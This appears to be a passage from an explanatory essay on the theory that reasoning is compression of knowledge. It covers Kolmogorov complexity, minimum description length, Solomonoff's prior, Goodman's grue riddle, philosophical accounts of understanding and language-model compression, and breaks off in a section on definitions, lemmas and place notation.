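# Reasoning as compression of knowledge: the theory, the objections and the evidence from language models

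## Code length, shortest programs and the kinds of reasoning

The compression theory of reasoning is the claim that to reason is to compress what one knows, by finding or using short descriptions from which one can recover much else. For example, Newton's law of gravitation is a line of algebra that, together with a few starting positions, can replace long tables of planetary observations and also give positions that no astronomer has recorded yet. The mathematics comes from the information theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948 and the theory of shortest programs that Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have made the connection between reasoning and compression concrete, because developers train them to predict text, and a good predictor of text is also a good compressor of it.

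Defenders of the theory mean different things by it. Some say reasoning is a search for shorter descriptions of what one has observed. Others say it is building reusable definitions and lemmas, making explicit what one's premises already contain, saving time, or extracting whatever a computer of limited power can learn. They share a vocabulary, most of which builds on one quantity, the code length.

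### From prediction to compression

A code is a rule that turns each possible message into a string of bits (zeros and ones) that a receiver can turn back into the message. Sensible codes give short strings to likely messages and long strings to unlikely ones. If a model assigns probability p to an outcome, the outcome's code length, or surprisal, is −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit for a fair coin toss, 3 bits for an outcome with a chance of one in eight, about 10 bits for a chance of one in a thousand, and zero for a certainty. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a survey written for philosophers, that when outcomes follow the model's probabilities, no code that a receiver can decode without ambiguity has a shorter average length. This shortest possible average is the entropy of the source, and rounding code lengths up to whole bits adds at most one bit to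 it.

A language model takes the text so far, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its code length is the sum of their surprisals. Dividing that sum by the number of characters gives bits per character, the usual measure for comparing models, where lower is better.

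Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, turns that sum into a file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) 
illustrates it with the four-letter string AIXI. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible letters in proportion to their predicted probabilities. The model gives A a probability of 45 per cent, so A gets the interval from 0 to 0.45. After A, it gives I a probability of 60 per cent, so I gets 60 per cent of A's interval, from 0.09 to 0.36. Each letter multiplies the interval's width by that letter's predicted probability, so the final width equals the probability of the whole string. The encoder then writes a binary number that identifies a point inside the final interval. The narrower the interval, the more binary digits this takes. AIXI is encoded as 0101010, which is seven bits, compared with 32 in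 a plain text file.

The receiver runs the same model, checks which letter's stretch contains the number, writes down that letter, and repeats. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, put the length of the whole encoded text at no more than 2 bits above −log₂ of the text's probability, however long the text is. Decoding still works when the predictions are poor, although the file is longer. But Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, stress that the predictions must be the same at both ends, because a mismatch can make the file unreadable. In practice, according to *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026), sender and receiver need the same model, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and coder settings.

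Developers train a language model by adjusting its parameters, or weights, to lower the average surprisal of the training text. That average is the text's compressed size per token, so ordinary training already optimises for maximum compression, as Delétang and colleagues point out.

How well a language model compresses text depends on whether one counts the size of the model. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, compressed a megabyte of English news from 2026, published after the release of the Qwen3 language models used in the experiment. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. The standard utility gzip took 3.03, and a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters took 0.60. But a receiver cannot decode the file without the model. When Greene added the weights of even the smallest model in the family (600 million parameters at one byte each), the total rose to 4,801 bits per byte,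 about six hundred times the size of the original text. Counting the weights matters because otherwise anyone could put the text inside the decoding program and report a compressed size of nearly zero. The weights add fewer bits per byte as the text gets longer. Greene extrapolates that the smallest model, with its weights included, would overtake zstd, a newer general-purpose compressor, at around 2.88 gigabytes of similar news.

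Prequential coding avoids sending the weights. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained models and train them in the same way on the text as it arrives. The total code length is the sum of the surprisals during training plus the length of the training program.

Turning a compressor into a predictor is harder than the reverse. The natural method gives each possible next token a probability according to how much it would lengthen the compressed file. Mazor and colleagues proved that efficient conversion is always possible for monotone compressors, which preserve the alphabetical order of their inputs, as arithmetic coding does. For other compressors, conversion can fail if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Most cryptographers believe these functions exist. If they do, there are data sources that one efficient compressor shrinks all the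 way to the entropy, while every efficient predictor misses the optimum by an amount that grows at least in proportion to the length of the data. The popular claim that prediction and compression are the same thing therefore holds when going from predictor to compressor, but the other direction requires a condition such as monotonicity. This condition matters for a theory of reasoning because a short encoding is of little use to a reasoner who cannot get predictions out of it.

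### The shortest program

Shannon's measure applies to sources, and it can give odd results for single objects. If a source emits every string of n bits equally often, a string of n zeros takes n bits to encode, like any other, although the phrase "n zeros" describes it in roughly log₂ n bits. It is also unclear which probability distribution to use to measure the information in a particular book.

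The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts, so defining it requires no probability distribution. Ten thousand ones in a row have a low K because a one-line loop prints them. The first n binary digits of π look patternless but also have a low K, because a fixed program can compute them given n, which takes about log₂ n bits to specify. For a record of fair coin tosses, the shortest program almost certainly amounts to "print" followed by the record itself.

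A counting argument shows that the last case is typical. There are fewer than 2ᵐ binary strings shorter than m bits, so fewer than 2ᵐ objects can have descriptions that short. Therefore, fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings can be compressed by more than ten bits. Compressors are useful only because the data people care about are highly unusual.

If a program receives y as input and has to print x, the fewest bits it can have is the conditional complexity, K(x|y). Let x be a thousand coin tosses and y the same tosses in reverse order. K(x) is about 1,000 bits, while K(x|y) is only the length of the instruction "reverse the input". Knowing y therefore shortens the shortest description of x by K(x) − K(x|y) bits, a quantity called the algorithmic mutual information, I(x:y). Strictly, Grünwald and Vitányi supply the shortest program for y instead of y itself, and with that adjustment x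 is as informative about y as y is about x, up to a constant. In discussions of reasoning, y usually stands for what the reasoner knows and x for the answer to a problem.

K depends on the programming language used, but the invariance theorem bounds the difference. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant C such that the two versions of K differ by at most C for every x. For example, one compiler written in Lisp can translate any Java program. The compiler followed by the shortest Java program for x is a Lisp description of x, so the Lisp complexity exceeds the Java complexity by at most the length of the compiler. The same argument works with the languages swapped.

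C does not depend on x, but it may be large. It hardly matters for very long strings, but for a short string it can outweigh everything else. Grünwald and Vitányi accept that the numerical value of K for one particular string means little. The dependence on language becomes a serious objection when someone uses program length to decide what to believe, as Solomonoff did with a prior that gives more weight to shorter programs.

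A worse difficulty is that no program can compute K. The reason resembles the Berry paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that nobody can describe in fewer than twenty words", a phrase that itself describes the number in twelve. If a program of 10,000 bits could output K(x) for any x, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose K is at least a million. The second program would need only the original 10,000 bits, a short loop and the number one million, so it would fit easily into 11,000 bits. Yet it would print a string that, by definition, no program under a million bits can print. The same contradiction arises for a program of any length, because one can replace the million with a larger number.

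Any real compressor still gives an upper limit on K, which is the combined length of its output and its decompressor. A search for shorter descriptions may eventually find the shortest, but in general there is no way to confirm that it has. K also puts no limit on running time. The shortest program for x may take longer to run than anybody could wait, and Goldberg and colleagues conclude that classical Kolmogorov complexity cannot by itself be the foundation for a theory of efficient learning. Later measures that account for time include logical depth, which is the running time of a near-shortest program, and epiplexity, which counts only the structure that a time-limited model can extract.

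### Minimum description length

Statisticians needed something they could calculate. Jorma Rissanen supplied it from 1978 onwards with the minimum description length principle, or MDL, which replaces the class of all programs with a restricted class of hypotheses. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, states the basic two-part version. The best hypothesis H for data D is the one that minimises

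L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number needed to describe the data with its help. Curve fitting shows the trade-off. A straight line through scattered points is cheap to state but leaves large errors to record. With n points, a polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through every one of them and leaves no errors, but stating its coefficients costs a great deal, and it usually predicts new points badly. The minimum tends to lie in between.

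A string of 1,000 bits contains 100 ones in no apparent order. Sending it literally takes 1,000 bits. If the hypothesis is a biased coin that gives a one 10 per cent of the time, encoding each one takes −log₂ 0.1, or 3.32 bits, and encoding each zero takes −log₂ 0.9, or 0.152 bits. The hundred ones take 332 bits and the nine hundred zeros 137, a total of 469. The receiver also needs the bias. Sending the exact number of ones, anything from 0 to 1,000, would take about 10 bits, but a thousand tosses cannot distinguish biases much less than about 0.03 apart. A coarse list of candidate biases is therefore enough, and identifying one takes ½ log₂ 1,000, or about 5 bits, plus a small constant. The overall total is about 474 bits.

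*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes another way to encode such strings. The sender gives the number of ones, then the string's position in a list of all strings with that many ones. Here the two parts take 10 bits and about 464 bits, so the total is again about 474 bits.

| Description of the string | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the data | Total |
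|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copy | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Biased coin | about 5 | 469 | about 474 |
| Number of ones, then position in the list | about 10 | about 464 | about 474 |
| Hypothesis that stores the whole string | about 1,000 | 0 | about 1,000 |

The last row shows the reason for counting the length of the hypothesis as well. Grünwald gives the example of a Markov chain, a model in which each bit depends on a fixed number of preceding bits. If that number is large enough, some chain assigns probability 1 to the observed string, so it fits perfectly without capturing any regularity in the data.

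A richer hypothesis can still give a shorter total description. If the data are 0001 repeated 250 times, a code based on a biased coin with a 25 per cent chance of a one needs about 811 bits, because the coin model does not capture the order of the bits. A Markov chain that looks back three bits predicts every bit after the first three with certainty. It has eight parameters, and even at a wasteful 10 bits each, the complete description stays below 100 bits.

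The main weakness of the two-part rule is that it has no natural choice of code for L(H), as it does for L(D|H), the code length of the data under the hypothesis. A different code for hypotheses may lead the rule to select a different hypothesis, at least in small samples. Rissanen's later versions of MDL reduce this freedom by assigning a single code to a whole family of hypotheses. Grünwald rejects the complaint that MDL assumes a simple world. On his reading, preferring short hypotheses is a strategy for small samples, and the same rule will select more complex ones as data accumulate.

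### Lossless and lossy compression

Everything so far concerns lossless compression, in which the receiver recovers the original exactly. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) contrasts this with lossy compression, which permits only an approximate reconstruction. Most photographs on the web are lossy, and any summary of a book is too.

Grünwald and Vitányi use an example that illustrates both lossless and lossy description, a record of the positions of heavenly bodies. A two-part description of the record gives the laws of gravity with some settings, followed by the measurement errors. This description is lossless, but it becomes lossy if the errors are dropped, and most people would say that the remaining part is what the astronomer has understood. Human knowledge is largely lossy in this way. The theorems about prediction and file size, however, concern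 lossless codes, and they apply to "understanding the gist" only if one first specifies which losses are acceptable.

### Induction and deduction

Induction is inference from observations to a general rule or a prediction, which the observations do not guarantee. *The Problem of Induction* (Henderson) gives an example that goes back to David Hume. Bread of a certain appearance has always nourished people, so they infer that the next loaf that looks the same will too, though it might not. Deduction is inference to a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true. If all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal, and no further observation can change that unless it shows that a premise is false.

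In a valid deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion, while in an induction they do not. People often distinguish the two by direction instead, saying that induction goes from the particular to the general and deduction from the general to the particular. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Problem of Induction*, gives a counterexample to each half. From the premise that all observed emeralds have been green, one may infer inductively that the next emerald will be green, which is a particular conclusion. From the premises that New York and Delaware each lie east of the Mississippi, one may deduce that everything that is either New York or Delaware lies east of it, which is general in form.

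Hume divided all reasoning into two kinds, demonstrative and probable, and argued that neither could justify induction. We can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature might change, so a demonstration cannot rule it out, and probable reasoning argues from experience, which already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Henderson thinks Hume was distinguishing reasoning that needs no experience from reasoning that relies on it, although readers often equate his two kinds with deduction and induction.

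Compression has an obvious role in induction. In *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Grünwald and Roos (2019) call MDL a theory of inductive inference, and the biased coin above is a small example, since it uses 1,000 bits to infer a rule about the next one. It is much less obvious how compression applies to deduction. The premises already determine a valid conclusion, so it is hard to see what is left to compress.

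### Chain of thought and reasoning models

Since about 2024 the word "reasoning" has also had a narrower technical meaning. A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before its final answer, such as the steps of a calculation. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought first. In reinforcement learning the model produces many attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an early example whose training method was published. Its engineers began with an ordinary language model and rewarded it for correct answers in a required format, which produced a preliminary version called R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's responses grew longer as its scores rose during training, and that it began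 to revisit its earlier text, often after a word such as "wait" or "alternatively". R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages, so for the final model the engineers collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational thinking before returning to reinforcement learning.

### Four tests for a definition of reasoning

Four tests help to show whether a definition of reasoning in terms of description length, however elegant, describes reasoning correctly.

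To pass the coverage test, a definition of reasoning must include both induction, such as learning from data, and deduction, such as proof. Leaving out deduction would exclude most of mathematics, and leaving out induction would exclude nearly everything that people conclude about the world.

To pass the lookup test, a definition has to distinguish reasoning from retrieving stored answers. A child who has memorised the times tables can say that seven eights are fifty-six without working it out, but has to work to multiply 4,812 by 377. The answers alone do not always show whether they were worked out or recalled. Two-part codes help somewhat, because a stored table of answers lengthens the hypothesis, as it did for the Markov chain that memorised its data.

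Reasoning also comes in degrees, and a definition should make them measurable, so that two investigators with the same evidence arrive at roughly the same ranking. Bits seem well suited to this, but K can't be computed and is defined only up to an unknown constant, so any figure we can obtain is an upper limit relative to some compressor. Greene got limits that differed by a factor of five when using gzip and a Qwen3 model on the same megabyte of news. The Qwen3 limit was lower before the model's weights were counted, and higher afterward.

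The effort test is the hardest for a definition built on K alone, because K measures the length of a program and ignores its running time. Reasoning takes time, for people and machines, and a definition should explain why. Let y be the product of two very large prime numbers and let x be the two primes. K(x|y) is tiny, because a few lines of code that try every possible divisor will print x, but running that code could take longer than the age of the universe.

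## The view that reasoning is a search for shorter descriptions

In the most literal version of the compression theory, reasoning is the search for a shorter description of what one already knows. Proponents often use astronomy as an example. Tycho Brahe spent two decades recording the positions of the planets, Johannes Kepler replaced the records with three laws, and Isaac Newton's mechanics then covered planets, moons, comets and tides together. Each new description was shorter relative to what it covered and let astronomers make predictions they could not make before.

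The argument for the view is that a regularity in a record makes a shorter description possible, because one can state the regularity once and leave out everything that follows from it. If no description is shorter than the record itself, the record has no regularity to find. Predicting from experience means relying on regularities, so anyone who does it well must have a shorter description of that experience in some form, even if they cannot put it into words. Solomonoff showed that, conversely, a predictor that gives more weight to short descriptions does almost as well in the long run as one built with knowledge of how the data arose.

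The view also makes room for reasoning without new observations. Li and Vitányi (1992), in *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity*, retell John Kemeny's account of how Einstein came to general relativity. Einstein had no new facts that special relativity failed to explain, but was convinced that a simpler theory could cover the known ones, and found a theory that merged two separate concepts, gravitational mass and inertial mass. (The history was less tidy, since astronomers already knew of a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not explain.)

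### Solomonoff's prior

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising probabilities with new evidence. It needs a prior, which is the probability given to each hypothesis before seeing any evidence, but it gives no way to choose one. To choose priors, Solomonoff invented what people now call Kolmogorov complexity.

Solomonoff treated each hypothesis as a program that prints a sequence of bits, and gave a program of l bits the weight 2⁻ˡ. A 10-bit program weighs 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The weight is the chance that l fair coin tosses spell out that program. No program may be the beginning of another, because then the weights could add up to more than 1. Solomonoff's first formula lacked this condition and its sums were infinite. Leonid Levin found a sound version in 1970.

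The prior probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾,

where l(p) is the length of program p, and the sum leaves out any program that merely extends another one on the list. After x, the probability that y comes next is M(xy)/M(x).

Solomonoff's prior turns prediction into compression, because the code length it gives a string x, −log₂ M(x), equals the length of the shortest program for x, K(x), up to an error that grows only with the logarithm of K(x). The surprisal of a continuation y is therefore roughly K(xy) − K(x), the number of bits one must add to the shortest description of x to make it cover y as well. The best prediction is the continuation that adds the fewest bits. This approximation is too loose to determine a single next bit, but it holds over long stretches. A finite string cannot be probable only because many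 long programs print it, since a theorem shows that any string with a high total weight also has a short program.

Solomonoff proved that the prior predicts well whenever a computable process μ generates the data. At each step, the probability that the prior gives to the next bit may differ from the true probability. Over an endless sequence, the squares of these differences have an expected total of at most K(μ) × (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 times K(μ). If a 100-bit program describes the process, the expected total is at most 35. A probability that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so on average the prior makes fewer than 140 errors of that size.

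Li and Vitányi separate inductive inference, which accepts or rejects a hypothesis, from inductive reasoning, which changes how strongly one believes it. They illustrate the preference for short hypotheses with an unknown machine that accepts strings of 1, 3, 5 and 9 zeros and rejects strings of 0, 2 and 6. A list of these cases describes the evidence perfectly but gives no grounds for guessing whether the machine accepts seven zeros. The smallest machine that fits the evidence has two states and accepts every odd number of zeros, so it would accept seven.

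With noiseless data like these, Solomonoff's method amounts to a search for the shortest program that fits. That program has the highest probability. When an observation contradicts it, its probability drops to zero and the next shortest program that still fits becomes the most probable. Longer programs that fit keep some probability too. The method thus combines William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest theory with Epicurus's older maxim to keep every theory that agrees with the observations.

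When data are noisy, a short hypothesis can be more accurate than one that fits the data more closely. If a third of the balls in an urn are white and 34 of 100 draws come up white, 17/50 fits the draws exactly, but 1/3 is shorter, compatible with the draws, and true. The minimum description length principle also balances brevity against fit, and Li and Vitányi derive it as a computable approximation to Solomonoff's method.

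### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, applies the idea to people. A logic student who has just crammed for an exam may know more facts about logic than the teacher, including a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that the teacher could not recite. But the teacher can rebuild that derivation, and many others, from a few basic facts, rules and heuristics. Wilkenfeld holds that understanding consists in having such a kernel of knowledge and being able to derive the rest from it.

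Under this definition, one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that her representation of it and her process for using that representation yield more useful information from a description that is accurate and shorter. Information is useful if it is the kind that matters in the context, so in a logic class, being able to name the fonts in the textbook does not count as understanding logic better. The person who understands better must also have some idea of which information is relevant.

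The definition is comparative, so it allows for very slight understanding. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter understands a little when she knows that he was late because a meeting ran long. His spouse understands more because she has been stuck in meetings herself and can work out from the same fact what sort of thing delayed the meeting and how he probably felt.

The pairing of representation and process also explains what rote learning lacks. A fellow graduate student of Wilkenfeld's memorised an entire soundness proof (a proof that a system's rules never lead from truths to a falsehood) so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten even a trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers how the proof is organised, knows the rules of the system, and fills in the rest. She would also be lost if she forgot the rules or how to do a proof by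 induction, but she can work out far more from what she remembers.

This partly passes the lookup test, since a stored answer on its own generates only itself. On this account, memorising answers is also compatible with understanding. Someone who has memorised the multiplication table up to 12 still understands multiplication if she can also produce the entries by repeated addition.

Wilkenfeld is least committed to the word "accurate". Philosophers disagree about whether chemists who explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, understood it. He keeps the word because he thinks accuracy improves understanding, but he would drop it if persuaded that understanding doesn't require accuracy. Some limit on falsehood is still necessary. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so without a limit, a person who believed one short contradiction could derive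 every statement from it and would count as having the best understanding.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *Why We Care About Understanding* that compression is a consequence of understanding and not the same thing. On their account, to understand a domain is to have a mental model of how its parts are connected. The model makes the domain more predictable, and people don't need to store what they can predict.

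Queloz and Beckmann mainly ask why people value understanding at all. They argue that it serves as a proxy for robust competence, the ability to cope with unfamiliar cases. People need to judge this competence because they constantly have to decide whom to trust and whom to learn from. A track record takes a long time to assemble and mostly covers routine cases, whereas asking a doctor to explain a diagnosis, or to say what would change it, takes minutes.

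They use the same point to explain why human understanding is so compact. Limited memory already favours models small enough for one person to remember, but a model that someone must also show to a patient or teach to a class has to be simpler still. Engineers who train a neural network only for accuracy don't push it to be simple, so they can end up with a model that predicts well but that nobody can interpret.

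### From understanding to reasoning

Neither of these accounts of understanding is yet an account of reasoning, because understanding is a state and reasoning is something a person does. Queloz and Beckmann place understanding between knowledge, which can be a passive store of isolated facts, and reasoning, which is active but need not concern any particular domain. Understanding and reasoning can each occur without the other. A pupil who learns Newton's law from a teacher acquires a short description without having searched for it. A detective who spends a week ruling out suspects and still has no theory has reasoned without finding a short description.

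An account of reasoning also needs a process and a standard for judging its steps. The natural proposal is that a person reasons when she moves among candidate descriptions of what she knows in a way that tends to reduce the total length of the description and whatever it leaves unexplained. Kepler's failed trials of orbits would then count as reasoning, because they were part of a search that tended towards a shorter total. The detective's week would also count if, as Li and Vitányi hold, a change in the probabilities is enough.

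The process in Wilkenfeld's definition goes from the kernel to the details, so it cannot be the search for shorter descriptions. Unpacking a kernel looks more like deduction, which doesn't obviously involve such a search. The view is therefore most plausible as an account of induction.

### Two ways to continue 1, 2, 4, 8, 16

The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 seems to continue with 32, because each number is double the one before, but a rule from geometry gives the same five numbers and then 31. The rule counts the regions inside a circle when every pair of points on it is joined by a straight line and no three lines cross at one spot. One to five points give the first five numbers, and six points give 31. The circle starts as one region, and each of the 15 lines and 15 crossings made by six points adds one more.

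In most programming languages, "double the last number" is a very short program. The circle rule is longer because the program has to count lines and crossings, but in other languages it is the shorter of the two. Subtracting each term from the next gives 1, 2, 4, 8, and repeating this gives 1, 2, 4, then 1, 2, then 1. Every row begins with 1. If the last row stays at 1 forever, the next entries in the rows above it are 3, 7 and 15, so the next term of the sequence is 16 + 15 = 31.

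Charles Babbage designed his difference engine in the nineteenth century to produce tables in this way, by repeated addition. With five columns set to 1, such a machine prints 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31. In a general-purpose language whose basic instruction continues a table of differences, the circle rule can be written as a list of five ones, but doubling needs a loop.

Suppose doubling takes 10 bits and the circle rule 30 in the first language, and the reverse in the second. Both rules fit the five numbers perfectly, so their relative probability comes from the prior, which depends only on their lengths. Doubling is therefore about a million (2²⁰) times as probable as the circle rule in the first language, and the odds are reversed in the second.

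A defender can point out that people rarely meet five numbers in isolation. Someone who copied them from a sheet of circle diagrams should use conditional complexity, which measures the length of a description given background knowledge, and the circle rule is short given the diagrams. This is an advantage of conditional complexity, but it doesn't explain how the person came to describe the background as they do.

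### Dependence on language and "grue"

A theorist can shorten any theory to one symbol by defining that symbol to mean the whole theory. Counting definitions towards a theory's length stops this trick, but the language's starting vocabulary still isn't counted. Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" shows how much the choice of that vocabulary matters. Call an emerald grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before the date was both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit that evidence equally well. But the first implies that an emerald first examined after the date will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

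In English the green hypothesis is shorter, because a definition of "grue" has to mention the date. But a language could have basic words for grue and bleen (grue with the two colours exchanged) instead of green and blue. Its speakers would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", so for them the green hypothesis would be longer.

Li and Vitányi write in *Philosophical Issues in Kolmogorov Complexity* that the paradox "disappears" with Solomonoff's prior, which favours the shorter program. But the paradox disappears only if the programming language resembles English in this respect.

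The usual reply is that, by the invariance theorem, a change of language alters the probabilities by at most a constant factor, and that Solomonoff priors based on different languages almost surely come to agree as evidence accumulates. That is correct if the language is fixed before the evidence accumulates. But for any finite body of evidence, some general-purpose language gives an absurd continuation the highest probability. If a bad choice of language makes the true process 1,000 bits longer to state, Solomonoff's limit on the total squared error rises by about 350.

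Waiting also requires a predictor that somebody can run, and nobody can compute Solomonoff's prior. Defenders answer that one can approximate it, for instance by stopping the search for shorter programs after a fixed time. This answer undermines the previous one, because Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable predictor does poorly on some computable sequence. One can construct such a sequence by repeatedly running the predictor and writing down the bit to which it gives the lower probability. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, and the predictor never does better on it than a coin toss.

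Solomonoff's prior avoids this argument only because it is uncomputable. Every computable approximation fails on some data. If two approximations fail on different data, their predictions may never converge, even when both are given the same observations. The guarantee that the choice of language will stop mattering therefore holds only for the uncomputable prior, which nobody can use.

A more modest reply is to give up the claim to neutrality. People share much of their biology and history, and their languages treat green as more basic than grue. Wilkenfeld, discussing a related worry of Wittgenstein's, suggests that even if nothing else favoured one way of continuing a pattern, it would still be useful to know which people continue it as we do. This is the most plausible of the replies, but it implies that part of induction happens before compression, because choosing the basic terms involves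 a judgement about what the world is like that counting bits cannot supply.

### Compression without understanding

Queloz and Beckmann test the link between compression and understanding by imagining that a stenographer had rewritten Brahe's catalogue in shorthand. The book would have been shorter, but nobody would have understood the planets any better. They use a .zip file as a similar example.

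Wilkenfeld answers objections of this kind by limiting the account to people. Somebody could in principle learn a proof by noting runs of similar symbols and memorising the rest, but it would be very surprising if anyone did. The kinds of compression people do use tend to help them understand. This is plausible, but it leaves open the main question of why those kinds of compression help, since brevity alone cannot be the reason.

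It also makes the account hard to apply to machines. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) drops the restriction to people and instead requires the system to contain a model that compresses the data better than a plain list would and supports reliable predictions. A system that has only memorised its data does not count as understanding it.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that all compression exploits some structure, and that one should ask which structure it exploits. Kepler's laws capture regularities in how planets move, while the shorthand captures regularities in how astronomers write. The shorthand may therefore shorten other catalogues in the same notation, but it gives no information about where Venus will be next month. Even a file compressor picks up some patterns, which is why Delétang and colleagues could turn one into a crude text generator. The reply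 works, but it adds a requirement to the theory. A reasoner needs a short description of the right thing, and has to decide what that is before measuring the description's length.

Paul Humphreys raised a more difficult case, from logic, in 1993. One can define "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives of propositional logic from a single one, the Sheffer stroke, where A ↑ B means "not both A and B". Jean Nicod found a single axiom in this notation from which the rest of propositional logic follows. This version of propositional logic has one of the shortest foundations of any theory, but it is also one of the hardest to follow.

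Wilkenfeld answers that for most of us a system built on the stroke is a matter of memorisation. Queloz and Beckmann call such a system a false economy, because its axioms are shorter but everything written with them is longer. "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). Their version of "A if and only if B" takes twelve letters, and a shorter version takes six: ((A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)) ↑ (A ↑ B).

This is true, but a user of the stroke can define the familiar connectives once and then write as briefly as anyone else, so the extra length is small and fixed. The lasting difficulty is that deriving any familiar theorem from Nicod's axiom takes many steps, which description length does not measure.

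### Short descriptions that are false

Li and Vitányi retell a story by the philosopher N. R. Hanson about a girl called Emma, who has never eaten a banana or been on a train. She travels from New York to Pittsburgh with a bag of bananas. The train enters a tunnel at her first bite and comes out at her second, and this pattern repeats for the whole trip. She tells her grandfather that every odd bite makes you blind and every even bite cures you. Her rule is short and fits everything she observed about bites and darkness.

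Wilkenfeld's accuracy clause excludes Emma's rule, but she cannot apply it on the train. A better reply is that she has compressed too few observations. Queloz and Beckmann note that the preference for short descriptions, applied to several domains at once, favours theories of wider scope. If Emma adds other meals, other journeys, and the passengers who sat in the dark without eating, her rule needs exceptions for almost all of them, while "tunnels are dark" does not. Solomonoff's method would also have kept the tunnel hypothesis under consideration and favoured it the first time she ate a banana at home.

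Emma still reasoned, so a definition of reasoning should cover her case. A definition that required true conclusions would exclude much of the reasoning in the history of science. False descriptions are a more serious problem for an account of understanding than for an account of reasoning.

The related problem of overfitting affects both. Wilkenfeld considers 22 data points that follow a quadratic curve with some noise. By his definition, a tenth-degree polynomial that follows the points closely may do better than the quadratic together with a list of its 22 exact errors. He accepts that the polynomial would give more understanding to someone who wanted to understand only those points. The quadratic is better for people who also care about data they have not seen.

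Queloz and Beckmann build this distinction into their formula. The aim is to find the model M that minimises

L(future data | M) + λ L(M),

where λ sets how much simplicity counts. Since nobody has the future data, people minimise the same sum for past data and hope that the result carries over. A larger λ guards against mistaking noise for a pattern. But whether the past is a good guide to the future is Hume's question again, and the formula assumes an answer to it.

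### How far the view succeeds for induction

Once a reasoner has settled on a language and on what to describe, the view gives a standard for ranking inductive conclusions and explains why a good conclusion goes beyond a list of the evidence. Solomonoff's theorem shows that a preference for short descriptions will not mislead for long if the data come from a computable process.

The theory explains much less about the search itself. Solomonoff's method weighs all programs at once, which nobody can do. In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied a more realistic learner that goes through a list of rules in a fixed order and always guesses the first one that fits all the examples so far. Li and Vitányi treat this as a computable approximation to Solomonoff's method.

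The procedure eventually finds the right rule for any primitive recursive function, a large class that includes most of the functions of ordinary arithmetic. No program can do the same for every computable function, because for any program one can construct a function that repeatedly contradicts its guesses, much as Putnam did with predictors. A learner must therefore exclude some rules before seeing any data. It also cannot confirm that its current guess is right, since the next example may refute it. Gold compared the learner to a child who will eventually learn a language correctly without knowing when that has happened.

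Searching in order of length also quickly becomes impractical. There are about a thousand strings of 10 bits to try as programs, and more than 10³⁰ of 100 bits. Kepler did not find his laws by going through every candidate in order of length, and a preference for short descriptions does not explain how he came to try the promising candidates.

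## The view that reasoning builds reusable definitions and lemmas

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and mathematicians keep extending their language. A definition gives a short name to a long expression. A lemma is a proved statement that later proofs can cite instead of repeating its derivation. On this view, mathematical reasoning compresses knowledge by adding definitions and lemmas, each built from earlier ones, until results that would be impractically long in the basic symbols fit on a page.

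The best argument for the view comes from logic. In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen proved that, in standard systems of logic, one can remove every lemma from a proof by replacing each use of the lemma with its own proof. Lemmas therefore never make a new theorem provable, but they can compress a proof that would otherwise be too long to write down. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) recounts an example that George Boolos published in 1984, an inference that takes a few pages to prove with a handful of lemmas. Without lemmas, any proof of it in a standard system would be too long to write down in the physical universe.

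### Place notation

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression Is All You Need*, trace the method back to place notation, the system of writing numbers in ones, tens and hundreds. In a tally whose only sign is a stroke for one, the number 347 takes 347 strokes. With extra signs for ten and a hundred it takes 14 signs: three hundreds, four tens and seven ones. (Ordinary numerals are shorter still, because a digit replaces the repeated signs and its position shows the power of ten.)

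A few names for powers of ten make large numbers short to write. Nine signs are enough to write any number up to 18, eighteen signs any number up to 198, and 27 signs any number up to 1,998. Every nine extra signs raise the limit about tenfold. A hundred is defined as ten tens and a thousand as ten hundreds, so each definition is only ten signs long, however large the number.

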